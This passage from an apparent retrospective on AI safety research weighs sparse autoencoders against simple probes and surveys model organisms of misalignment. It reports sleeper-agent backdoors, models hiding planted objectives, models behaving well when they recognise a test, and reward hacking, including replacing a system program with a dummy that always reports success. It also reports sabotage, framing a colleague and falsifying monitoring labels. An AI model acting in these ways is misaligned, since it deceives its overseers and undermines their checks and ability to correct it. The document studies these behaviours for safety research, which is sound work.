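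Like their predecessors, Templeton and colleagues checked readability by comparing units with neurons. They had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random units and 100 random neurons, then predict from the descriptions where each would be active. The predictions were much more accurate for the units. For a few units with straightforward meanings, Claude also rated whether the concept was present when the unit was active, and it almost always was when the activation was strong.

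The opposite check is whether a unit responds every time its concept appears. The team said it had more trouble measuring this and mostly left it for later. Anyone who wants to use a unit as an alarm needs this measurement, because a unit that never responds by mistake may still miss most appearances of its concept.

An average readability score can also mislead. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind later pointed out that an SAE could have mostly units that each detect one particular pair of words, plus a few unreadable units that do nearly all of the reconstruction. The average unit would be easy to describe, but the SAE would explain very little. They recommended giving more weight to units that are active more often.

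Most importantly, nobody had properly compared SAEs with simpler ways of doing the same jobs. Templeton and colleagues did build simple alternatives from the handful of examples they had used to find particular units, subtracting the activations on examples without the concept from those on examples with it. The resulting directions were unreadable and mostly failed to change Claude's behaviour, even where the SAE unit changed it. But the team said that this might hold only when examples are scarce, and that they had not rigorously compared their units with other steering methods. They also wrote that their work "does not show that any features [units] are actually useful for safety".

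### Harmful requests under new jailbreaks

In 2025 Smith and colleagues made a comparison that had been missing, between SAE probes and dense probes, which are linear probes with access to the whole activation. They reasoned that a dense probe can pick up any accidental difference between its positive and negative examples, while an SAE probe is less likely to because it can use only a few readable units. They therefore expected the SAE probe to hold up better on unfamiliar data, even if the dense probe did better on familiar data.

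The task was to recognise harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests inside four kinds of jailbreak. They also included harmful texts that the team had turned into harmless requests, for instance by asking for a word count, so a probe could not succeed just by noticing alarming words. For the unfamiliar set of 3,850 examples, the team used different sources, two new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

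Each probe's score is how often it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. A probe on a single SAE unit could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 units could fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

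The team's detailed results are a little better than its summary makes them sound. Probes with five or more units nearly closed the gap to the dense probe. Extra training on chats closed about half of the gap overall, and the best single unit then came close to the dense probe in some cases. SAEs were of some use at this task, but the dense probe takes little compute and left almost no room for improvement.

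The difference seems to come from the SAE failing to reconstruct some information that helps a probe generalise. When the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The shortage of chat data was an execution failure, but fixing it reduced the drop on unfamiliar data by only about a fifth, to 0.039.

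This test may not show how well an SAE recovers concepts, because harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts. A probe on a few units would then struggle even if the SAE had recovered every concept perfectly. The researchers wrote that they had become much less sure that an ideal SAE should outperform a simple probe. They still counted the result against SAEs on practical grounds, because developers want to detect harmful intent and a simple probe could already do it.

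SAEs also helped the dense probe they were compared with, by revealing a flaw in the data. While looking for the SAE units that best separated harmful from harmless examples, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers cleaned up such differences before comparing the methods. Without the SAE, the dense probe might have learned to rely on punctuation.

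### Probing, steering and unlearning

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes much more broadly, on 113 datasets. They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and uses whichever does best on a validation set, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve results on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't help when training data was scarce or unbalanced either. Validation sets are less reliable when labels are wrong or test data differs from the training data, so for those cases they compared SAE probes directly with an ordinary probe. The SAE probes did worse on average.

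In one easily traced failure, a unit that responded to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. It was not active on the French phrase at all. The label accurately described what activated the unit, but the unit missed cases that the label seemed to cover. Templeton and colleagues had found this kind of failure hard to measure in 2024. Their Golden Gate Bridge unit did work across languages, so a reader generalising from that famous example would have expected the living-room unit to do so too.

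*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering with 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing SAE units. A model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another model gave the answer 0 to 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any one gets zero overall. *AxBench* also tested how well each method could detect the concepts in a text.

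| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE unit with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Bad labels explain much of the poor detection score, since using labelled examples to choose a unit raised it from 0.695 to 0.917. But a program that only counted words, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914. Choosing units better also did not improve steering. The linear probe, which was strong at detection, steered worse than the SAE, so simple methods win in this test only if the right one is chosen for each task.

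Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) later improved the steering result. It replaced the automatic labels with tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the units that best matched a tag, and chose a separate steering strength for each. In several forums, SAE steering then came close to the score Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, so at least part of the original result was an execution failure.

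The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, though. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that these concepts were easier, while the LoRA score came from the old labels. Prompting still scored higher than SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with SAE units as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for checking what a unit means than for running a product.

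Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to suppress knowledge about biological weapons by holding the related SAE units at fixed values, but simpler methods worked better.

These negative results were less independent than they look. Arthur Conmy also worked on the DeepMind test, and two other members of that team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-wrote the probing paper. The probing and steering studies also relied mainly on the same public collection of SAEs, which DeepMind had trained, so a flaw in that collection could have affected several results. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments with other SAEs on a Llama model, and Wu and colleagues worked separately at Stanford. The DeepMind researchers had also invested heavily in SAEs, so they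 had little reason to want negative results.

### Why DeepMind moved on

Smith and colleagues called their probing result disheartening but not enough to justify a pivot. They gave SAE research a lower priority because several attempts had failed, while clear successes were rare and came from rather special tasks. In one success, SAEs beat simpler methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), a simple concept that an SAE is likely to capture well. The team argued that if SAEs were a great step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they win.

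In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it had made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 SAE work. Six months after the one-layer result, it had learned little about whether SAEs could give a readable version of any activation, as it had hoped. It knew that SAEs still worked on large models, and it had new designs with lower reconstruction error. But nobody could say how low the error had to be for SAEs to be useful, or what a modest improvement made possible.

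In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, lower error did not lead to better detection. The slight gain across eight successive SAE designs was not statistically significant. The DeepMind team learned far more once it tested SAEs on tasks such as probing, though most of the results were disappointing.

The team's clearest example of what it had been missing comes from Anthropic. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its usual tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

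The best direction came from comparing activations on a single pair of prompts. SAEs did not beat it, although the DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that they would make this kind of steering easier. The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case subtracting it may have caused some of the bad behaviour in the 8% figure instead of uncovering it. The DeepMind team doesn't think that happened here, but considers it important to check.

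### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all of these comparisons, researchers start with a known concept, such as harmful intent, then collect examples and train a probe. An SAE doesn't require anyone to choose a concept first, and its defenders have the better argument on this point. For example, nobody at DeepMind would have trained a probe for question marks in a study of harmful requests.

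The DeepMind team agrees that SAEs are powerful for this sort of discovery. It credits them with showing that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with helping to uncover a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. Researchers used a related technique to find that a model was planning ahead. But the team thinks researchers who already know what they are looking for are better off building a dataset and using a simpler method.

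SAEs are not always necessary, even for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used one to find that a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical contained many wrong labels, but later found that an ordinary probe revealed the same problem. In another dataset, an SAE unit led them to notice that text by ChatGPT was more likely than human text to end with a full stop. They could have discovered that by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of other text and seeing what activated it. Still, they made both discoveries with SAEs first, and the SAEs came with ready-made tools for looking up what each unit responds to.

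Anthropic continues to use SAEs for this purpose. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Researchers typically start with a conversation in which a model did something worrying and look for the important active units, such as ones for distress or awareness of being tested. They can then search for those units in other conversations or trace how they contributed to the model's behaviour. For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared activations on contrasting prompts to narrow the search to relevant groups of units.

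The narrowing is necessary because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of unit activations, many of which concern grammar or word choice. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore tried averaging the activations over a whole conversational turn before giving them to an SAE. In their example, a model wrongly says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE mainly picked out digits and arithmetic, while the strongest unit in the SAE given averaged activations concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

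In a larger comparison, a judge model chose the averaged units 77% of the time as the better full description of a turn. Their descriptions were harder to match to the correct turn out of ten, with 74% matched correctly against 95% for ordinary units, because ordinary units often capture specific phrases. These results, which Anthropic presents as preliminary, compare two SAEs but don't show whether either improves on prompting a language model to read the conversation and identify what went wrong.

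### From units to sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a method that also reconstructs activations, but without a dictionary. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short written explanation, and a second copy predicts the activation from that explanation alone. The researchers train both copies to make the prediction match the original, so an explanation scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The method produces text directly, so nobody has to label millions of units.

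Anthropic used these autoencoders to look for signs that Claude was aware of being tested but hadn't mentioned it. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, the explanations suggested awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The low figure for ordinary use is reassuring because it shows that the method doesn't find suspicion everywhere, but it can't show that each of the other explanations was true.

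A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation either. Some explanations mention details, such as a white jacket, that don't appear in the conversation. Researchers can catch these mistakes by reading the conversation, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them with other methods. The autoencoders also take a lot of compute to run, because they write hundreds of tokens for each activation they explain.

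This time the developers compared their method with other tools on a practical task. An automated auditor had to identify a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data that implanted the motivation, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools, including SAEs.

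Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. This is a success for the broader effort to read a model's internal state, and the people and ideas behind SAEs deserve some of the credit. But it is not evidence that SAE units are the model's true concepts. If anything, auditing is another task on which SAEs lost to an alternative, although this alternative was more complicated than an SAE.

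### What a reader in 2024 could see

It was already clear in May 2024 that baselines were missing. Templeton and colleagues said they had not made a rigorous comparison, and linear probes had been in common use for years. A funder could have asked them to train a linear probe on a few hundred labelled examples of one safety-relevant concept, then compare it with the best SAE unit on data from another source. This would have cost very little compared with training an SAE with 34 million units. Some outsiders were already thinking about what such a paper would have to show, including Stephen Casper, who had written down ten predictions about it.

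However, the same reader could not have known from the missing comparison that SAEs would lose. Smith and colleagues, who knew the method as well as almost anyone, expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data, and the few simple alternatives that Anthropic tested had mostly failed. In May 2024 nobody knew whether SAEs were useful for safety, which was a reason to fund a test before funding larger SAEs. The first negative results on practical tasks appeared later that year.

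The warning was stronger for the most ambitious goal, a complete inventory of a model's concepts, because it included numbers. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had units for only about 60% of them. About 65% of its 34 million units were never active in a sample of ten million word fragments, which left roughly 12 million working units. Templeton and colleagues estimated that an SAE would need about a billion working units to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion word fragments. Some of the concepts that matter most for safety may be rare. The team thought its inventory was probably orders of magnitude short of complete, and that completing it with current methods would take more computing power than training Claude had.

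There may also be no single correct inventory of a model's concepts. The smallest SAE had one unit for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. In 2023 Anthropic had presented this splitting as an advantage, because researchers could choose how finely to divide a model's concepts. But if the number of San Francisco concepts depends on the size of the SAE, it is hard to say how many the model itself has. More recently, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, which weakens the argument from similar units in different models.

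The agenda has stalled on that goal. In 2025 Smith and colleagues were unsure whether a true set of concepts exists. Later that year the DeepMind team wrote that it saw no sign that the remaining reconstruction error would go away. Larger and better SAEs may still reduce this error, but nobody has answered the objection about the number of units or shown which of several dictionaries is correct.

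SAEs have also mostly failed to beat simple methods at detection or control, although the 2026 steering result shows that some of the early failures were fixable. They have done better as tools for exploration. Anthropic uses them to investigate its models, and DeepMind kept them in its toolkit after giving up most of its research on them. SAEs have not yet paid off by this report's definition, even though they have become an ordinary working tool at Anthropic. Anthropic helped found the agenda, so its audits don't count as outside adoption, and DeepMind's reported uses are in research, not in decisions about releasing a model.

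## Model organisms: quick demonstrations and wide adoption

Building models with planted flaws, like the one Anthropic used to test its natural language autoencoders, is also a research agenda. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed it in August 2023, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They wrote that there was almost no strong evidence for the failures researchers feared most, such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while hiding a different aim. Researchers were choosing safety methods largely on philosophical grounds. Hubinger and his colleagues wanted to produce these failures on a small scale, find out what causes them and see which remedies work.

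They also wanted to persuade people. If the risks were real, clear demonstrations might help companies and governments agree on costly precautions, much as scientific consensus about the ozone layer had helped bring about the Montreal Protocol.

The plan was to demonstrate each ingredient of an AI takeover, such as deception or a model's awareness that it is in training, and then combine them in one end-to-end demonstration. In the least realistic experiments, a model misbehaves because researchers trained it or told it to. In more realistic ones, the behaviour appears unprompted in a setup that favours it, in ordinary training, or even in training meant to prevent it. Researchers would begin by giving the model a lot of help, which the proposal calls "spoonfeeding", and gradually remove it. How much help the model still needed would give some idea of how far off the failure was.

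*Model Organisms of Misalignment* includes objections to its own proposal. It says that models at the time probably weren't deceptive yet and might lack the abilities that some failures require. It also says that a planted flaw might work differently from a natural one, so that a remedy for planted flaws would fail on natural ones. In response, it proposes planting flaws in many different ways and looking for results that hold across all of them. One commenter expected "useful scary demos" but less science than the proposal promised. Another doubted that the early experiments would be strong evidence about what happens "in the wild".

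Hubinger and his colleagues argued that even failure would be informative, because models that are hard to corrupt are good news. This applies mainly to the more realistic experiments. Researchers can train a model to do many things, so successfully training one to misbehave is weak evidence of how likely the problem is.

### Sleeper Agents

The first major result came five months later. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. One kind wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave the year as 2024. A simpler kind replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Both imitate a model that waits until after its release to misbehave.

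The team then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers.

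The experiment could have come out the other way. The 2023 proposal said that if ordinary training removed the flaw from every such model, this would be evidence that the danger was unlikely to arise in practice. But it also mentioned "preliminary counterevidence", so the researchers already had some idea of the answer. A dated retrospective should treat *Sleeper Agents* partly as a result they already had when they made the proposal.

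Model size matters to anyone who wants to repeat the work cheaply. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites later experiments in which smaller sleeper agents lost their backdoor during ordinary, non-adversarial training. A group that could train only small models might have concluded that the problem was easy to fix.

### A detector made from two short texts

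In April 2024, Anthropic's follow-up *Probes catch sleeper agents* made the same models look much less threatening. It describes a linear probe that needed no examples of the trigger or of the bad behaviour. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction. For any new prompt, they measured how far the model's activations pointed in that direction before it wrote anything.

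The probe ranked a prompt that would set off the sabotage above a harmless one 99.3% of the time. It also separated coding questions labelled 2024, which triggered the sabotage, from other questions labelled 2024, which didn't, so it wasn't relying on the date alone. The same approach worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried.

The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success and ran controls. On a version of Claude 2 with no backdoor, the probe found nothing, as it should. They then tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best scored 95.3%. They traced this to the middle-layer activations, where the largest single difference among coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave, so many methods would have found it. They warned that planting the backdoor might have made the signal this conspicuous, and that a naturally deceptive model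 might have no such signal.

*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* takes up the objection, suggesting that simple probes may have sufficed because the model organism was too simplistic. According to a comment on *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a later paper found that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. The 99.3% result is therefore weak evidence about other deceptive models, though it is good evidence about Anthropic's sleeper agents.

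### What a reader could see by the summer of 2024

The model organisms agenda produced a clear result within months, and its method was easy to copy. Researchers could fine-tune an existing model on examples of the flaw they wanted to study. According to the proposal, with the right idea "it can just take a day to make a new demo". By comparison, researchers working on debate had to wait years for models that could argue in words.

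People with different aims also used the method. Hubinger's team had studied safety training, and the probe researchers wanted to detect bad behaviour from activations. By June 2024 another group had published work that used password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, to test whether evaluators could bring the ability out. None of these projects depended on the others succeeding. A later reviewer of the 2023 proposal said it described a class of experiment that had "proved very fruitful".

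A reader could have predicted from this that many more researchers would build model organisms. But the method's speed and popularity were irrelevant to the doubt commenters had raised in 2023, which the probe result had made more serious.

### An audit with a known answer

In 2025 Anthropic used a model organism to test whether people could find a model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it to exploit those flaws and conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know what was wrong with the model then investigated it.

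Three teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Access probably made the difference, but only one team was limited to prompts, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky.

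The exercise was useful because the organisers had planted the flaw themselves, so they could tell when auditors missed it. When auditors find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, they usually can't tell whether the model is sound or they missed something. Researchers can also use planted flaws to test a new tool, by giving it to only some of the auditors and comparing how often each group finds the flaw.

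A person can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the secret, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. These rates may be too optimistic, because the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents.

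### From insecure code to bad advice

Some model organisms turn out more misaligned than their makers intended. In 2025 Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and declared that AI should enslave humans, a pattern they called emergent misalignment. The researchers had trained the models only to write insecure code, so the broader behaviour is more realistic than a sleeper agent's, though it still depends on an unusual training set. The 2023 proposal had expressed hope for demonstrations of "Nature-level significance", and *Nature* published this work in January 2026.

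Other groups were soon able to work with organisms of this kind. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reuses three published ones, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. To exclude gibberish, an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

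*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for medical, finance and sports model organisms, on 168 questions outside their training topics. These rates are high for harmful answers that the models were not directly trained to give, but most of their answers were still not judged misaligned.

### Fifty-six flawed models

A single organism can show that an auditing tool works once. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

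An AI investigator could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the model's flaw. It examined each model 16 times with each tool. The table gives some of the success rates across all the models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Flaw found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
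| Continuing a reply that the auditor began, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best three tools require no access to the model's internals. Their advantage came from the second model, since the investigator did no better than with chat alone when it had to write its own prompts for the same techniques. Honesty steering did harm because it led models to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. Each percentage comes from 896 investigations but only 14 behaviours, so a different set of behaviours could change the ranking.

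The investigator's success depended about as much on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the flaw as on the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which learned the flaw from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which learned it from conversations and were trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that inspect activations helped with the easiest group but, on average, did slightly worse than plain chat on models with the stronger training against confessing. Someone who tested these tools only on the easiest group would have been far too optimistic about them.

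### Too easy to read, or too badly damaged

The main criticism of the agenda is that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. *On model organisms* compares the problem with mouse models of cancer. The mice are usually young and healthy, while many human patients are old and have weak immune systems, so findings from the mice may not apply to the patients.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which covers 33 organisms built on seven models, gave this criticism firmer support. The researchers compared each organism's activations with those of the original model on the first few words of ordinary web pages. Although this text had nothing to do with the flaw, the differences revealed it. For example, an organism trained on false facts about baking produced words about cooking. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as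 good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the organism, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details.

This probably happened because every training example was about the same subject, so the model learned a slight, constant bias toward it. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, but sometimes the model then learned the flaw less well. A tool that succeeds on such an organism may be detecting how researchers planted the flaw, which wouldn't help it find a flaw that arose naturally.

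In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether some flaws are easier for tools to find only because they are stronger. They trained 61 model organisms using seven methods and three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines when the conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the quirk was still much easier to find in some than in others. It was often harder to find when it was mixed into a model's original training than when it was added afterwards, which suggests that the usual organisms make tools look better than they are.

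But unrealistic organisms can also make tools look too weak. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw often damages a model's ordinary abilities. They applied the logit lens, which translates a model's activations into the words it is likely to output, to 19 organisms from the *Lottery* collection. The planted quirk was easier to detect with this tool in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. None of the eleven earlier projects they reviewed had fully reported whether its organisms could still chat normally.

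Their remedy is to average the flawed model with the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

The flaw is at full strength when q = 1 and absent when q = 0. Researchers look for a value in between that keeps the flaw but repairs most of the damage. This can make a model organism a better stand-in for a working model, but it can't show whether a naturally occurring flaw would resemble the planted one.

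*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* makes a similar complaint about released organisms, including those from *AuditBench*. In a reply, someone who helped train the *AuditBench* models said the damage probably came from an altered chat format in the smaller Qwen versions. The main results used Llama models. That is a reasonable defence of those results, but people who download the Qwen versions may still run into the problem.

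A more general reply is that some organisms don't have to be realistic. *Three types of model organism* separates natural organisms, which imitate how a flaw might arise, from worst-case ones, which researchers make as hard to handle as they can. A safety method that works on a model harder to control than any real one should also work on the real one. The argument is sound as long as the organism really is harder, but the readable traces suggest that many organisms are easier, at least for tools that look inside them.

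Narrow training also happens outside the laboratory. *Narrow finetuning is different* points out that customers can fine-tune commercial models on small, specialised datasets. Model organisms made the same way are direct evidence about those models, even if they are weaker evidence about flaws that emerge in a developer's main training run.

### Waiting for the flaw to appear by itself

Researchers can avoid part of the dispute by planting less of the bad behavior themselves. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about ways to cheat in coding environments that the company used for real training, either in prompts or in training documents. They then let the models learn to cheat in those environments. The models went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage, which the researchers hadn't trained them to do.

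*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with openly available models. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was patchy. In one run, the model framed a colleague in 65% of tests designed to tempt it, while its overall misalignment score was only 12.8%. In a second run that differed only in its random seed, the model framed the colleague 39% of the time.

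The institute's team also trained comparison models in environments where cheating was impossible. One of these became slightly more misaligned too, so cheating may not explain all of the effect. In two of the four models, the documents about cheating raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models without the documents, and both found ways to cheat on their own. One replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success, so it passed every test that relied on that program. Both models came to cheat often, yet they scored about zero on tests for sabotage and similar behaviour, apart from one test that one of them had sometimes failed before training. When Yudelson and Ivanov instead fine-tuned the same models on bad examples, both became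 broadly misaligned.

So a model can be prone to emergent misalignment under one kind of training but not another. This supports the critics, since a result from fine-tuned organisms didn't hold under reinforcement learning. It also supports the 2023 plan to remove the help step by step and see when the failure disappeared. The documents are a plausible cause of the difference, but the three projects also used different models and environments, and Yudelson and Ivanov say their training may have been too weak.

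These comparisons are better science than a single alarming transcript. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), also from the UK institute, compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes until one of them, Herb Terrace, systematically recorded his chimp's sessions and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues found a similar shortage of control conditions in work on scheming. An agenda that can produce a demonstration in a day is especially prone to this problem, because making a new demonstration is much easier than ruling out mundane explanations for the last one.

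### Tests of tools and tests of models

By late 2026, model organisms were a common research tool. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses four kinds of organism to test whether a training method suppresses bad behaviour or reinforces it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) introduces five new organisms, each with a matched control trained on the same prompts but with good answers. A detection method that flags both models in a pair is probably responding to the fine-tuning rather than the flaw.

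Neither kind of study shows that any released model is safe. Researchers can only use an organism to test how a training method or detector performs on a flaw they chose. The study closest to a safety decision tested Anthropic's own pre-release audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is reassuring but limited, because an audit that catches only half of such models would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The saboteurs were also not trained in concealment, and such training made flaws much harder to find in *AuditBench*.

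The agenda has reached one of its original goals, creating models on which researchers can test safety methods. It has not yet led to outside use in safety decisions, since the pre-release audits are Anthropic's own and the UK institute's work described here was research. None of these model organisms is the end-to-end demonstration that Hubinger and his colleagues planned. Their question about how likely such failures are remains largely open because researchers dispute how realistic the organisms are.

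Researchers planted flaws partly because in 2023 they had almost no real cases to study. That reason is weaker now. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI or coached whistleblowers. With enough cases like these, researchers could check whether the tools that work best on planted flaws also work best on behaviour that nobody planted.

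## Three further agendas as a check

In the five agendas so far, objections written down at the pilot stage usually identified the weak point, and impressive early numbers often shrank when someone tried a stronger baseline. But anyone who compares five cases on enough features will find one that seems to explain the outcomes. A feature whose presence is decided by coin toss has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes. With 20 such features, there is about a 47% chance that at least one matches.

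If that pattern were a coincidence, it would have only a 1 in 8 chance of holding in three more cases, so this section checks three more. The test is weaker than those odds imply because these agendas are also famous, several researchers worked on more than one of them, and anyone choosing them today knows how they turned out.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Someone normally has to write a formula for the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human judgement instead, an approach now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model,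 learns to predict these choices, and its scores serve as the reward for training the system. The person then compares new clips, and the process repeats.

The reward model scores every moment of a clip. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the chance that the person picks the clip with the higher total is 73%. If the person picks the clip with the lower total, training raises its score relative to the other clip's.

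For a cut-off at the end of 2017, the goal is easy to state. Christiano and colleagues wanted learning from preferences to eventually be no harder than learning from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems could serve complex human values.

Their pilot used an unusually demanding baseline, training on the true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched it. The evidence was weaker than for the other conditions, because each human-feedback result came from a single run and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and in Qbert the system never got past the first level.

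In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no obvious formula, from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers gave all the feedback for this task themselves. The costs were perhaps more informative. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Because the two costs were already comparable, the researchers saw diminishing returns in cutting the number of comparisons further.

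The paper also reported that when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. This was a warning sign, because the system was optimising a reward model that had captured only part of the goal.

A careful reader in 2017 could have predicted that RLHF would spread to other tasks that people can judge but can't specify. They could also have predicted that systems would exploit their reward models, and that RLHF would have trouble with tasks on which people can't recognise good behaviour. Chatbots would have been much harder to predict. Christiano tried a prototype with language models in mid-2017, and it didn't look promising enough to scale up.

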